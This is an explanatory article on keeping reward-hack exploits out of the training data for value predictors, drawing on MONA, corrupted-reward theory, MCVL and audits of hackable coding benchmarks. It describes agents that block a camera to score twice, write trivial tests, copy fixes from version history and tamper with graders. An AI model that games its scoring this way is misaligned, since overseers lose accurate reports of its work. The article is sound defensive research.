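# Training value predictors on data kept apart from reward exploits

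## What a value predictor is and why its training data matters

A value predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates how well a task will turn out if an AI agent takes a given action now. Developers use these estimates in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an agent acts, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. On a long task, a coding agent may make hundreds of edits before anyone runs the tests, and the final score carries little information about which edits helped. A value predictor lets the developer score each edit as it happens. But the predictor usually learns from the recorded results of earlier attempts, and if cheating inflated some of those results, it learns to give high scores to the steps that set up the cheating.

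The basic terms are few. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a board position or the current contents of a code repository, and picks an *action*. The environment returns a *reward*, which is a number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, and an *episode* is one complete attempt at the task. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode if it keeps following its policy. (Developers often discount later rewards, so that a point ten steps away counts for less than a point now.) Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy whose action a in each state s maximizes

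r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that comes next, v(s′) is its value, and E is an average over what might happen. All the planning sits in the second term. An action that earns nothing by itself still gets reinforced when it leads to a state from which rewards are likely.

Nobody can calculate v exactly outside toy problems, so developers fit a model to examples. Each example pairs a state and an action with a *label*, the number the model should output. The easiest label to get is the *realized outcome*, the score the environment recorded when the episode ended. Designers care about the *intended value*, which differs from the realized outcome wherever the environment or its scoring has a *loophole*, a flaw that lets a bad result earn a high score. A *reward hack*, or exploit, is the use of a loophole to earn a score that the intended result would not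 earn.

### Camera Dropbox

A small grid world shows the problem. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) adapted it from a toy model by Stuart Armstrong and named it Camera Dropbox. The board is four squares by four, with two boxes on it and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent should push one box into the hole and stop. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera registers a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The camera needs a clear line of sight, so an agent that first blocks its view with a box can push both boxes into the hole and earn the point twice.

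Suppose the honest delivery takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20. The environment then records a reward of 0.92 for the honest episode and 1.80 for the hacked one. The researchers also defined an ideal reward, which the agent never receives. It gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, so the hacked episode scores 0 before step costs are subtracted.

The push that blocks the camera is a *setup action* because it earns no points itself but makes the second delivery possible. Reward hacking is multi-step when the high return requires at least two steps together. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating is hacking in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues, who make this distinction, expect multi-step hacking to be much harder to catch, partly because an early step can disable the checks on a later one.

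Ordinary reinforcement learning reliably finds the camera hack. The researchers released their training records, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, reports the final rates from them. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the intended thing in 7.7%. The agent trained with the researchers' alternative method hacked in 0% of cases and did the intended thing in 99.9%.

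### MONA

That method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It deletes the second term of the formula above, so that the agent trains only on what its current action earns. Deleting the term and doing nothing else leaves an agent that cannot plan. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that optimizes one step at a time without guidance does not learn the task. So an overseer puts the foresight back by judging, at each step, how useful the action is likely to be later. The agent now maximizes

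r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the instantaneous reward from the environment and r_A is the *non-myopic approval*. A value predictor that supplies r_A is a *foresight model*.

An agent has a *control incentive* over some quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. In the paper's Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the state that the action directly produces, the immediate reward, and the approval. They prove this by drawing a diagram of what affects what and following the arrows from the action to the rewards that count towards the objective. Under MONA, no such path runs through a later state.

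The paper acknowledges that this guarantee is limited. An agent can still stumble on a setup action that happens to look good, and it still gains by making its action look good to whoever approves it. For a foresight model, the second gap is the main concern. A trained value predictor takes only the current state and action as input, so the theorem formally applies to it, and later events cannot change the agent's reward for this step. But if the predictor has learned to rate blocking the camera highly, the agent is rewarded for blocking it immediately, and the approval term reintroduces the hack.

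This affects how to read the 0% figure, because the approval in that experiment came from what was in effect a perfectly clean value predictor. In a 4×4 grid, the researchers could compute the best policy for the hidden ideal reward and use its value function. They also tested worse foresight by adding random noise to the value function, in a version of the experiment that computes the agent's behaviour exactly instead of training a neural network. The one-step agent then performed the task less consistently, but even with large noise they could find a somewhat longer planning horizon that gave strong performance and no hacking. Random noise is a less serious fault than contamination, though, because it does not systematically favour the push that blocks the camera.

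In an experiment with language models, the quality of the approval again accounted for part of the result. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote unit tests for a programming problem, earning reward for correct tests, and then wrote code, earning reward for passing its own tests. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code was also used to train the choice of tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was given the problem of sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It scored lower on the recorded reward but higher on tests that the researchers had held back.

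Filan (2025), interviewing co-author David Lindner for the AXRP podcast, asked why the MONA agent had not also written trivial tests, since trivial tests are correct. Lindner answered that the language model grading the tests probably had some bias towards more comprehensive ones, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered this bias a fair stand-in for a human overseer's sense that ten identical tests are odd. It is therefore unclear whether myopia alone produced the good tests.

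### Six ways to construct approval

So the source of r_A matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Further down the list, the approval depends more on the outcome the agent achieves.

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action if it would help with that. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive, since the overseer has to be capable of the whole task.
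2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without observing what the agent then does. Judging a plan is easier than making one, so more strategies get through. The authors expect this to be the right choice often, and their main experiments used it.
3. The overseer delegates the prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market. In another of the paper's environments, an agent summarizes a loan application and must not use the applicant's nationality. Traders might notice nationality hidden in the wording of the summary and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve a hack without knowing it.
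4. The overseer finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and the reward at the end becomes the approval. Hacks that the overseer would never complete earn nothing. But the agent gains from nudging the overseer into completing one unawares, and the authors saw this happen in the loan environment when a frozen model took the overseer's place.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer scores the result. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no reason to use loopholes that it lacks.
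6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer computes approval from the final reward exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA then has no benefit at all.

A result in the paper's appendix makes the last item on the list precise. If r_A is the value function of the policy that is optimal for the recorded reward, then the MONA agent's policy is also optimal for that reward. The paper presents this as reassurance that a short-sighted agent can be competent. But in Camera Dropbox, the optimal policy for the recorded reward blocks the camera, so the MONA agent would block it too.

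A value predictor trained on realized outcomes has no separate place among the six. It makes forecasts, like a prediction market, but it learns only from episodes that some agent has completed. How close the result comes to ordinary reinforcement learning depends on which agent completed them and in what environment. The authors left it to others to test the spectrum in realistic settings, and apart from Heath's small pilot with learned approval, most of that work remains to be done.

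### Why train on outcomes at all?

The inventors of MONA would rather nobody did. Approval, they write, should not depend on direct observations of what an action led to, and they rule out several existing techniques that generate step-by-step scores automatically from final results. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, their blog post on the method, exclude any step reward "reverse-engineered from outcomes". That describes the labels of an outcome-trained value predictor rather exactly. (The same post accepts prediction markets as a source of approval, where the paper's list is warier.)

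Filan described the failure to worry about by comparing three overseers. One who doesn't foresee that an action will pay off gives it no special credit. One who foresees both the payoff and the bad method behind it withholds approval. The failure occurs when an overseer foresees the payoff but not the method. Lindner agreed, and said he could not easily think of scenarios in which a person would predict the payoff that well without seeing the method. A predictor trained on final scores fits this description by construction, because its labels record each episode's score but not how it was earned.

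The opposing argument starts from the fact that people predict long tasks poorly. The paper gives the example of Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant, and the paper concedes that MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Filan thought the example was overstated, since commentators began to make sense of the move once they saw it, but he added that Go programs have found opening moves whose purpose becomes clear only about ten moves later. A predictor trained on finished games would have much less difficulty with such moves, and its labels would be sound because the scoring in Go has no loophole.

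Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, go further and treat human foresight as a hazard in itself. A user who rates a chatbot's advice on the spot has to guess how it will work out, and training on such ratings can reward the chatbot for manipulating that guess. They propose that raters judge the advice after seeing a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight helps against flattery, which is a single-step hack, but invites multi-step hacks. They would keep foresight and deal with flattery by other means. Which side is right probably depends on whether the outcome is hard to fake, like a customer's experience with a product, or easy to fake, as the output of a scoring script may be.

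Lindner told Filan that collecting approval feedback is expensive and probably costs more than MONA saves in computation. Collecting outcomes costs almost nothing by comparison, because every training run produces a score for each episode, and a single 50-step episode yields 50 labelled examples.

A developer who uses the easily collected labels therefore needs to keep them apart from exploits, and there are four main ways to do this. The developer can gather episodes in *patched environments*, which are versions of the original with the known loopholes removed. The developer can also use training episodes from different tasks, in the hope that what the predictor learns will carry over but the exploits will not. A *trusted reference policy*, a fixed agent that the developer believes does not seek exploits, can generate the episodes or finish those that another agent began. Finally, the developer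 can keep the original episodes and use a *hack detector*, which is a rule, model or person that flags the hacked ones for removal before training. No published experiment appears to compare these four methods on value predictors, and much of the evidence comes from training agents' policies instead.

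## How an exploit reaches the training label

An early action can earn a high label because good work tends to follow it or because a successful hack does, and the number looks the same either way. An exploit travels from the environment to the agent's reward along this path:

setup action → hack → inflated score → label → value predictor → reward to the agent

A coding agent might write its own tests before it writes the program, as in the test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. Suppose it writes tests so weak that wrong programs pass them, then gets stuck and submits a program that does little more than pass them. The developer's software labels every step of the episode with the resulting pass, including the first. A value predictor fitted to many such episodes learns that passes tend to follow weak tests. When the developer uses the predictor to train a new agent, that agent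 earns a reward as soon as it writes weak tests, even if it never completes a hack.

### From recorded result to label

Developers can use Monte Carlo estimation, which restarts an agent from a given step several times and counts how often it succeeds, instead of copying one final score onto every step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two versions of the label. The soft version is the share of the K continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard version is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

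Those formulas come from mathematics, where answers are checked against a key. Coding tasks usually use a test suite instead, and a continuation that passes the tests without solving the task counts as much as one that solves it. The hard label is more vulnerable to such exploits. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task honestly but exploits the tests in one continuation out of ten. The soft label then averages 0.1, while the hard label from eight continuations equals 1 with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57.

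In both versions, the label depends on both the step and the agent that continued from it. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a model trained on such labels estimates the completing agent's chance of reaching the right answer, which can differ a lot from whether the step was correct. The paper focuses on weak agents, whose failures after a sound step make the label too low, whereas an agent that hacks well makes it too high.

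*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a process reward model, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts eventual success. A person who judges the opening step on its merits could mark weak tests as bad work even when the episode ends in a pass.

### The arithmetic of an inflated label

When the only outcomes are pass and fail, the effect of hacking on a label is a simple sum:

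expected label = V + U

V is the intended value, here the share of episodes after an action that end in a program that really works. U is the share of episodes that pass only through a hack. Every recorded pass belongs to one group or the other, so the two shares add up to the pass rate. (With graded scores, U becomes the average excess of the recorded score over the intended one. The hacked Camera Dropbox episode recorded 1.80 and deserved −0.20 after step costs, an excess of 2.)

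The sum assumes that the grader never rejects a working program. If it does, the label falls by the share of episodes wrongly rejected. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders and found that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct work, while unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. So U is usually the larger worry for coding agents.

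U is also narrower than the share of episodes that contain cheating. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 173,561 coding episodes and distinguished attempted shortcuts from those that produced a program that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A shortcut that fails the visible tests adds nothing to U, because the recorded score is a fail. A shortcut whose program passes both the visible and hidden tests also adds nothing, judging by those tests. *HackTrace* found 150 such episodes among those in which the agent could not edit the tests.

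In this example with invented numbers, the coding agent starts 100 tasks with careful tests (A) and another 100 with weak tests (B). Honest work solves 60 tasks after A and 40 after B, because careful tests help the agent find its own bugs. When honest work gets stuck, the data-gathering policy tries to hack, which adds 2 passes after A and 50 after B.

| Opening | Solved honestly (V) | Passed only by a hack (U) | Expected label |
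|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful tests | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| B: weak tests | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The predictor prefers B by 0.28, although A is better by 0.20. In general, the labels rank a worse action B above a better action A whenever

U(B) − U(A) > V(A) − V(B)

that is, whenever the difference in hacked passes exceeds the difference in honest ones. Here, 0.48 exceeds 0.20 comfortably. The two openings would tie at 22 hacks after B, so the policy could leave most of its 60 stuck tasks unhacked and still reverse the ranking.

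Hacks make up 56% of the passes after B, and real training runs have produced higher shares. In reinforcement learning runs by Jiang and colleagues, cheating accounted for 82–91% of passing solutions until strong penalties cut the share to 1–5%.

The example also assumes that the policy hacks only when honest work has failed. A policy that hacked first would also replace some honest solutions with hacks, which would lower V and raise U.

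### When inflation is harmless

If U is the same for every action, each label rises by the same amount, so the ranking and the gaps between labels don't change. More realistically, a sloppy grader might pass a fixed fraction f of failed programs, whatever the agent did earlier. U then equals f(1 − V), so the worse action gains more. But the label becomes f + (1 − f)V, which still rises with V as long as f is below 1. With f = 0.5, A would get 0.80 and B would get 0.70, which halves the gap but keeps the order. In the running example, the ranking flips because the share of failures that turn into passes depends on the earlier action. It is 5% after A (2 of 40) and 83% after B (50 of 60).

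The experiments on this point trained policies, not value predictors. Many of them used methods that compare each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. Gupta and Joshi show that a constant rate of false passes cancels out in this comparison, leaving a weaker signal in the same direction, provided the rates of false passes and false fails sum to less than 1. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested random errors in unit-test results. When 5% of correct programs wrongly failed, raising the rate of false passes from 5% to 50% lowered the peak score only from 0.892 to 0.878.

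That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the same experiment still reached 0.781 when both error rates were 50%, which made the verdict a coin toss. Much of the score evidently did not depend on learning which programs were correct. All the runs also shared one random seed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random grading errors with errors that the model could learn to trigger. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random false passes slowed learning but didn't change final accuracy much. They then made the grader accept any answer that contained a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

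The two words came with different behaviour. The "Certainly" model put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, whereas the "python" model wrote code and made up the code's output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger as the average true score of the outputs that contain it, relative to other attempts at the same problem. A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. This matches the ranking condition above, in which false passes do the most damage when they go to actions with a low intended value. The overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer, the initial error rate fell but the final result got worse.

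Harmful triggers that were rare at the start of training tended to disappear, because the policy received too little reward for them before it learned to do without them. This finding probably does not carry over to value predictors trained on a fixed set of episodes. The expected label for B is an average over only the episodes that opened with B, so it is 0.90 whether half of all episodes open that way or one in a hundred, though the estimate is noisier when they are rare.

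### Why the scores cannot expose the hack

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that, without further assumptions or independent evidence, a developer cannot find the inflated labels by studying scores, however many there are. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* turns it into the reward the agent observes. The function may leave the reward unchanged in most states but return 1 in a corrupt state, whatever the true reward is. In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum.

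The proof constructs a second world by replacing every true reward r with 1 − r and changing the corruption function so that observations stay the same. Any agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, but its true rewards in the two always add up to 1 per step, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other. Every agent's worst-case *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible policy, is therefore at least half that of the worst agent. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the shower reward is false or whether it is real and the reward for baking cakes is false.

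This theorem allows any corruption, but most graders are right most of the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that only a few states can be corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can move around freely. Even with these restrictions, they construct cases in which an agent has nearly the worst possible average regret, whether it treats observed rewards as the true rewards or only as evidence about them.

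The coding agent's label of 0.90 after B would be the same whether 100 episodes produced 90 honest solutions or 40 honest solutions and 50 hacks. A million more episodes would make the 0.90 estimate more precise but would not show how many of the rewarded solutions were hacks.

Everitt and colleagues trace the difficulty to *self-observing* states, whose reward the agent learns only while it is in them, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reward. Weak tests have much the same property, since they grade the episode that produced them. The remedy is to observe a state's reward from elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state from at least one state known to be safe. Without a safe state, it needs more than 2q observation points, of which at most q are corrupt, so that a majority vote gives the right answer. The hidden tests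 in HackTrace are an observation of this kind, with 12 cases per problem that the agent had no part in writing.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, make the same point about learned value functions. Their method starts from hack-free experience, and they argue that without it, a learned estimate of return cannot distinguish real progress from reward hacking. The four ways of gathering training data get this outside information from different sources.

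### Where each method acts on the path

U is the product of how often honest work gets stuck, how often a stuck task has a usable loophole, and how often the policy successfully exploits that loophole.

Patching an environment removes the loophole, so the setup action no longer leads to a pass whatever the policy does, but the developer has to know which loophole to remove. A trusted reference policy uses the loophole less often but leaves it open, so the developer relies on a belief about how the agent behaves. Training on different tasks changes which loopholes occur. The new tasks may contain loopholes of their own, and the developer has to assume that what the predictor learns about good work transfers to the original tasks better than any tendency to value exploits.

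A hack detector acts after the agent has completed the hack and the environment has recorded the score, so it only affects which finished episodes become training data. If it uses evidence that the score does not contain, such as hidden tests or the agent's edits, it provides the independent observation that Everitt and colleagues call for.

Removing a loophole or replacing the policy is an *intervention*, which changes a cause before the episode plays out. A stuck task that would have ended in a hack now usually ends in failure, and that failure stays in the data and lowers the label. Filtering is *selection*, which keeps or discards episodes based on their results. When the detector discards a hacked episode, it also discards the evidence that honest work got stuck on that task. The episodes that remain after B come disproportionately from tasks the agent could solve, so even a perfect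 detector that discarded all 50 hacks would leave B with 40 passes in 50 episodes.

An evaluation by METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, shows how much the treatment of cheating can affect a result. METR estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several informative long tasks. All three estimates come from the same runs and differ only in how cheating was treated, though METR considers none of them robust,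 and it was measuring an agent's ability, not training a predictor. Marking a cheating attempt as failed is also not quite equivalent to making the cheat unavailable, since the model might then have solved the task honestly.

Interventions can also reveal a cause that inspection misses. In the loan environment, the monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the ordinary agent's summaries. Farquhar and colleagues then changed the applicant's nationality while keeping the rest of the application and the correct decision fixed. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not, which showed that nationality was influencing the ordinary agent's decisions. A developer could test the weak-tests opening similarly, by restarting the same episodes just after the tests are in place, closing the loophole, and measuring how far the pass rate falls. If the policy hacks only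 when honest work has failed, and does not use the time it saves to solve more tasks, the fall equals U.

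## Gathering data in environments with the loopholes removed

A developer can keep an exploit out of the labels by patching the loophole before gathering any data. The developer builds a copy of the environment in which using the loophole earns nothing extra, while the observations, available actions and rewards for ordinary work stay the same. The developer then runs the data-gathering policy in the copy, labels its steps with the realized outcomes and fits a value predictor to them as usual.

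In the running example, the loophole is that the agent's own tests decide whether its program passes. Scoring the program with hidden tests instead closes it. The agent still writes tests and sees their results, but they no longer affect the score. If the hidden tests catch every wrong program, the 2 hacks after careful tests (A) and the 50 after weak tests (B) become failures. A's label falls from 0.62 to 0.60 and B's from 0.90 to 0.40, which puts A ahead by the correct margin.

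In some environments the patch is a small change to a formula. *SimHack* (2026), which is about predicting reward hacking before training begins, uses programming puzzles with the reward

r = 0.5 × [the program compiles] + 3 × [it passes the full tests OR the loophole check]

where each bracket equals 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise. In one version, the loophole check runs a test function that the agent can write itself. In another, it runs only the examples printed in the problem statement. Deleting the loophole check from the formula would close either loophole without changing the puzzles, the prompts or the reward for an honest solution.

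Once a loophole is removed, it can no longer inflate a label, whatever the policy tries, but every other loophole still can. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that retrieved the finished fix from a project's version history or copied working code from leftover build files. Hidden tests would not stop this, because the copied program works. A predictor trained on such episodes would still learn to value searching the history, which is useless on a new task that nobody has solved. The developers closed this loophole with a separate patch that deleted the revealing history and the leftover copies.

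A patch may also stop only some of the hacks it targets. If it stops the same share p of them after each opening, the labels become 0.60 + 0.02(1 − p) for A and 0.40 + 0.50(1 − p) for B. A's label is again the higher one once p exceeds about 58%.

Failed attempts to hack can distort the labels too. A policy that tries to hack before working honestly will fail in the patched copy on tasks it could have solved, so the labels will be too low for an agent that works honestly. The developer could first train the policy in the patched copy until it stops trying to hack, but the policy might then write weak tests so rarely that the predictor has few examples of them.

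Researchers who study policies already build environments in pairs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains models to hack in a coding environment with known vulnerabilities, and trains control models in a copy with all those vulnerabilities patched. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants two known loopholes in a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. It detects only the planted hacks, so any loopholes already in the tasks go unobserved. Training one value predictor on each environment in such a pair would test the method with fairly little work.

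### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Opryshko and colleagues come closest to that test with a method called Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for a single step, and a value function, a value predictor that learns partly from its own later estimates instead of waiting for the final score.

Both models start from initial data that contains no reward hacks. For four small grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in *Safe* variants, which are copies of the *Full* environments with the loopholes removed. For three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, they recorded random movements in the original environment, because these almost never trigger the hacks.

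The agent then moves to the Full environment, where a gate decides which new experience it may learn from:

1. The gate compares the reward just received with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the gate makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
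3. It estimates how well each copy would perform, adding the reward model's predictions over n simulated steps to the value function's estimate of everything after that. Both models stay fixed during the comparison.
4. The agent stores the experience if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If not, the agent discards it and the environment resets.

In the grid world Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but pressing a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5 points. A copy trained on that reward learns to keep pressing the cell, which moves the box down. The reward model was trained only on the Safe variant, where moving the box down is bad, so this copy gets the lower score and the gate rejects the spurious reward.

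Opryshko and colleagues prove that the gate is reliable if its estimates are accurate. Suppose the estimated return of every relevant policy is within ε of its true intended return. The difference between two estimates is then wrong by at most 2ε, so the gate rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

The main difficulty is the assumption that ε is small, which requires models trained largely on hack-free data to already give accurate estimates for policies that hack. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many admissions.

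The researchers ran each task with ten random seeds. They compared MCVL with the ordinary learner it was built on, an *Oracle* trained on the intended reward, and a *Frozen* policy that stopped learning after the seed data. The ordinary learners hacked the reward, while MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle in all seven tasks. The Frozen policy did much worse in the MuJoCo tasks, unsurprisingly, since its seed data were random movements. The gate made training in the MuJoCo tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

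In Box Moving, the researchers varied the amount of pretraining in the Safe variant. Without pretraining, MCVL hacked as much as the ordinary learner. Some runs avoided hacking after 100 steps of pretraining and all did after 300, although most had not yet learned the best policy even for the Safe variant. The seed data apparently needed to teach the models only which direction was good, which is fairly easy to learn in a world with one box.

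Simpler gates did worse. A version that discarded every surprising reward also lost legitimate information and never reached the best performance. Another version, which compared the agent before and after a single training step, did not reliably prevent hacking because the value function and the reward model already favoured the hack by the time one step changed the policy. Evidently, a predictor first trained on exploit-free data can lose the benefit of that training if it keeps learning from environments that still have the loopholes.

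### A frozen reward model without the gate

The most informative comparison for patched training data is the *Freeze RM* version, which removes the gate. The researchers froze the reward model after pretraining and let the agent learn in the Full environment from the model's predicted rewards instead of the recorded ones. This is close to training a predictor on clean data and then using it where the loophole still exists, except that the frozen model predicts single rewards, not eventual outcomes.

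| Task | What inflates the recorded reward | Seed data | Did Freeze RM match the Oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that pays 5 points when pressed | Safe variant without the cell | Yes |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | Safe variant without the switch | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut that costs nothing when the supervisor is away | Safe variant with the supervisor always present | No |
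| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered | Safe variant without the bucket | No |
| Reacher | 50 points for holding a robot arm in one small region | Random movements | Yes |
| Ant | A bonus for hard ground contact at speed | Random movements | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | A bonus for a low front end at speed | Random movements | Yes |

Freeze RM matched the Oracle in five of seven tasks, so clean data alone was often enough. But in three of those five, the data came from random movements in the unpatched environment. Freeze RM succeeded in two of the four tasks that had a patched copy. Opryshko and colleagues consider the Tomato Watering comparison unfair, because MCVL succeeded there only with a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes, and such a simulation would not help a version without the gate.

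Absent Supervisor is the clearer failure, with nine of ten seeds ending below the worst Oracle seed. The likely cause is the patch, which keeps the supervisor present throughout the Safe variant. In the Full variant the supervisor is absent half the time, which is when the loophole exists, and the reward model had to extrapolate because it was never trained on that situation. Hidden tests are a better patch in this respect, since the predictor still receives weak tests and only the score changes.

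Even the full method became less reliable when the two environments looked less alike. The gate rejected hacks less consistently when the number of supervisors increased from one to ten, although this changes only what the agent sees. In one Ant run without the gate, the agent found errors in the frozen reward model, and the predicted return rose far above what was achievable while true performance collapsed.

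### How many loopholes are there to find?

The researchers knew which loophole to remove from each grid world, but developers of real training environments usually don't know which loopholes theirs contain. Audits from 2026 suggest that there are many.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models could not see the graders' code. They hacked 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in the widely used benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. A language model judged which passes were hacks, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) released an overlapping collection of 331 hackable environments. They point out that these exploits are specific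 to individual tasks, so a developer cannot remove them all by repairing the shared grading software.

Shared software also has flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool that reads a benchmark's code and constructs an exploit for it. They found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine, including Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. This near-total figure is higher than the 53% from Zeng and colleagues at least partly because Wang's tool could study the grading code and look for one weakness common to every task.

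A hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the environment. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured the rate on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in Python projects. Rajan counted a task as hackable if the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Both models saw part of the reference fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, the newer model's rate was 32.0%. Some of the differing patches may be valid alternative fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes gives 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one.

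Running the patches showed that when the attacker could not see the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix. An audit that assumed every pass by an attacker was a hack would have counted these fixes as hacks.

Rajan's check of recorded data is more relevant to training labels than these figures, which all describe what an attacker can do when told to cheat. The developers of an open coding model had trained it on episodes they kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan examined 873 of these patches that did not match the reference fix. He found that 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the task described, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. In a second public training set, the rate of fixes judged wrong was 5.4%. No person checked these verdicts, and a second model that reviewed the first set gave a higher rate.

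These rates are far below the 56% of passes after B that were hacks in the running example. But they are averages over whole datasets, and the rate can still be high after one particular kind of action. The audit counted wrong patches but did not trace which steps tended to precede them.

These audits are easy to confuse with studies of the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. Rajan notes that OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found such tests in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks.

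### Repairs that fail and repairs that go too far

Blocking a known exploit is much easier than making an environment secure. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark once, the original exploits almost stopped working. But when they ran their tool again, only four of the patches had cut the hack rate by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit. Most of the failed patches were in benchmarks where the agent and the grader share an environment, which lets the agent interfere with the grading. On four better-isolated benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the hack rate below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

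Zeng and colleagues therefore begin by moving the grader into a separate environment and copying over only the files it needs. One model then attacks the grader with access to its source code, and another repairs whatever the attack exposes, for up to 15 rounds. On one task, successive attacks interfered with the functions that compare answers, then fabricated the answers, and then ended the tests early, and each attack led to a new repair. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, later failed in all three of its attacks on the final grader but succeeded in all three against a version that the researchers had repaired only once.

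Across 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, the procedure cut Opus 5's success rate by about 83% (from 69.9% to 12.1%) when the model could not see the grader's code, but by only about 36% (from 99.3% to 63.1%) when it could. If a training policy's hacks fell by the same proportions, the smaller cut would leave the wrong opening ahead in the running example, which needs a cut of 58%. An agent in training is probably somewhere between these two cases, because it usually cannot read the grader but can learn what the grader accepts from its scores on many attempts.

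Manual repair hasn't removed all the loopholes either. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan still found hacks in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) recommends auditing fresh attempts after every repair, since replaying old exploits only tests whether those exploits still work.

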